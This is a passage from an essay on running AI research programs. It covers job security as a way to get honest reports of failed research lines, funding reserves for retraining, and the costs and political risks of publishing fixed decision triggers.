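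Staff will be more honest about disappointing results if those results don't threaten their jobs. Researchers have little reason to report that their line of research isn't working if they expect a long search for work afterward, like the one that followed the end of MIRI's old research. The program could promise everyone whose line is closed at least a year of employment, time to retrain and a choice among open posts. It could also credit researchers for designing a test that counted against their own line.

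For people who stay, the main cost of keeping this promise is the half year of retraining already included in the earlier calculation. Some will prefer to leave and continue the same research elsewhere. Supporting 18 people for six months without work in return would cost 45% of the program's annual payroll, which a small institute may not have. A funder could hold a reserve for several institutes, since they are unlikely to close research lines at the same time unless one AI model breaks all their tools.

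### The costs of binding rules

A precise trigger can give a false impression of knowledge. The payoffs and error rates here are invented, and real researchers would disagree about all of them, so they should try other reasonable numbers before adopting a rule. If small changes reverse the decision, the lines have nearly equal expected payoffs, and the program shouldn't move many people because of one test.

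Publishing triggers also carries a political risk. Critics could accuse Anthropic of breaking its promises because it had made specific ones, a charge that a company with no thresholds would have avoided. Programs may therefore decide to set thresholds they will never reach, or to word them vaguely. Funders can weaken this incentive by asking every applicant for a trigger and treating a well-explained revision as normal.

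Some work should have no trigger of this kind. The Howard Hughes evidence suggests that pressing researchers for early success can discourage the most original work. Early theoretical projects need only one review, after two years, and no people or money should move automatically before then.
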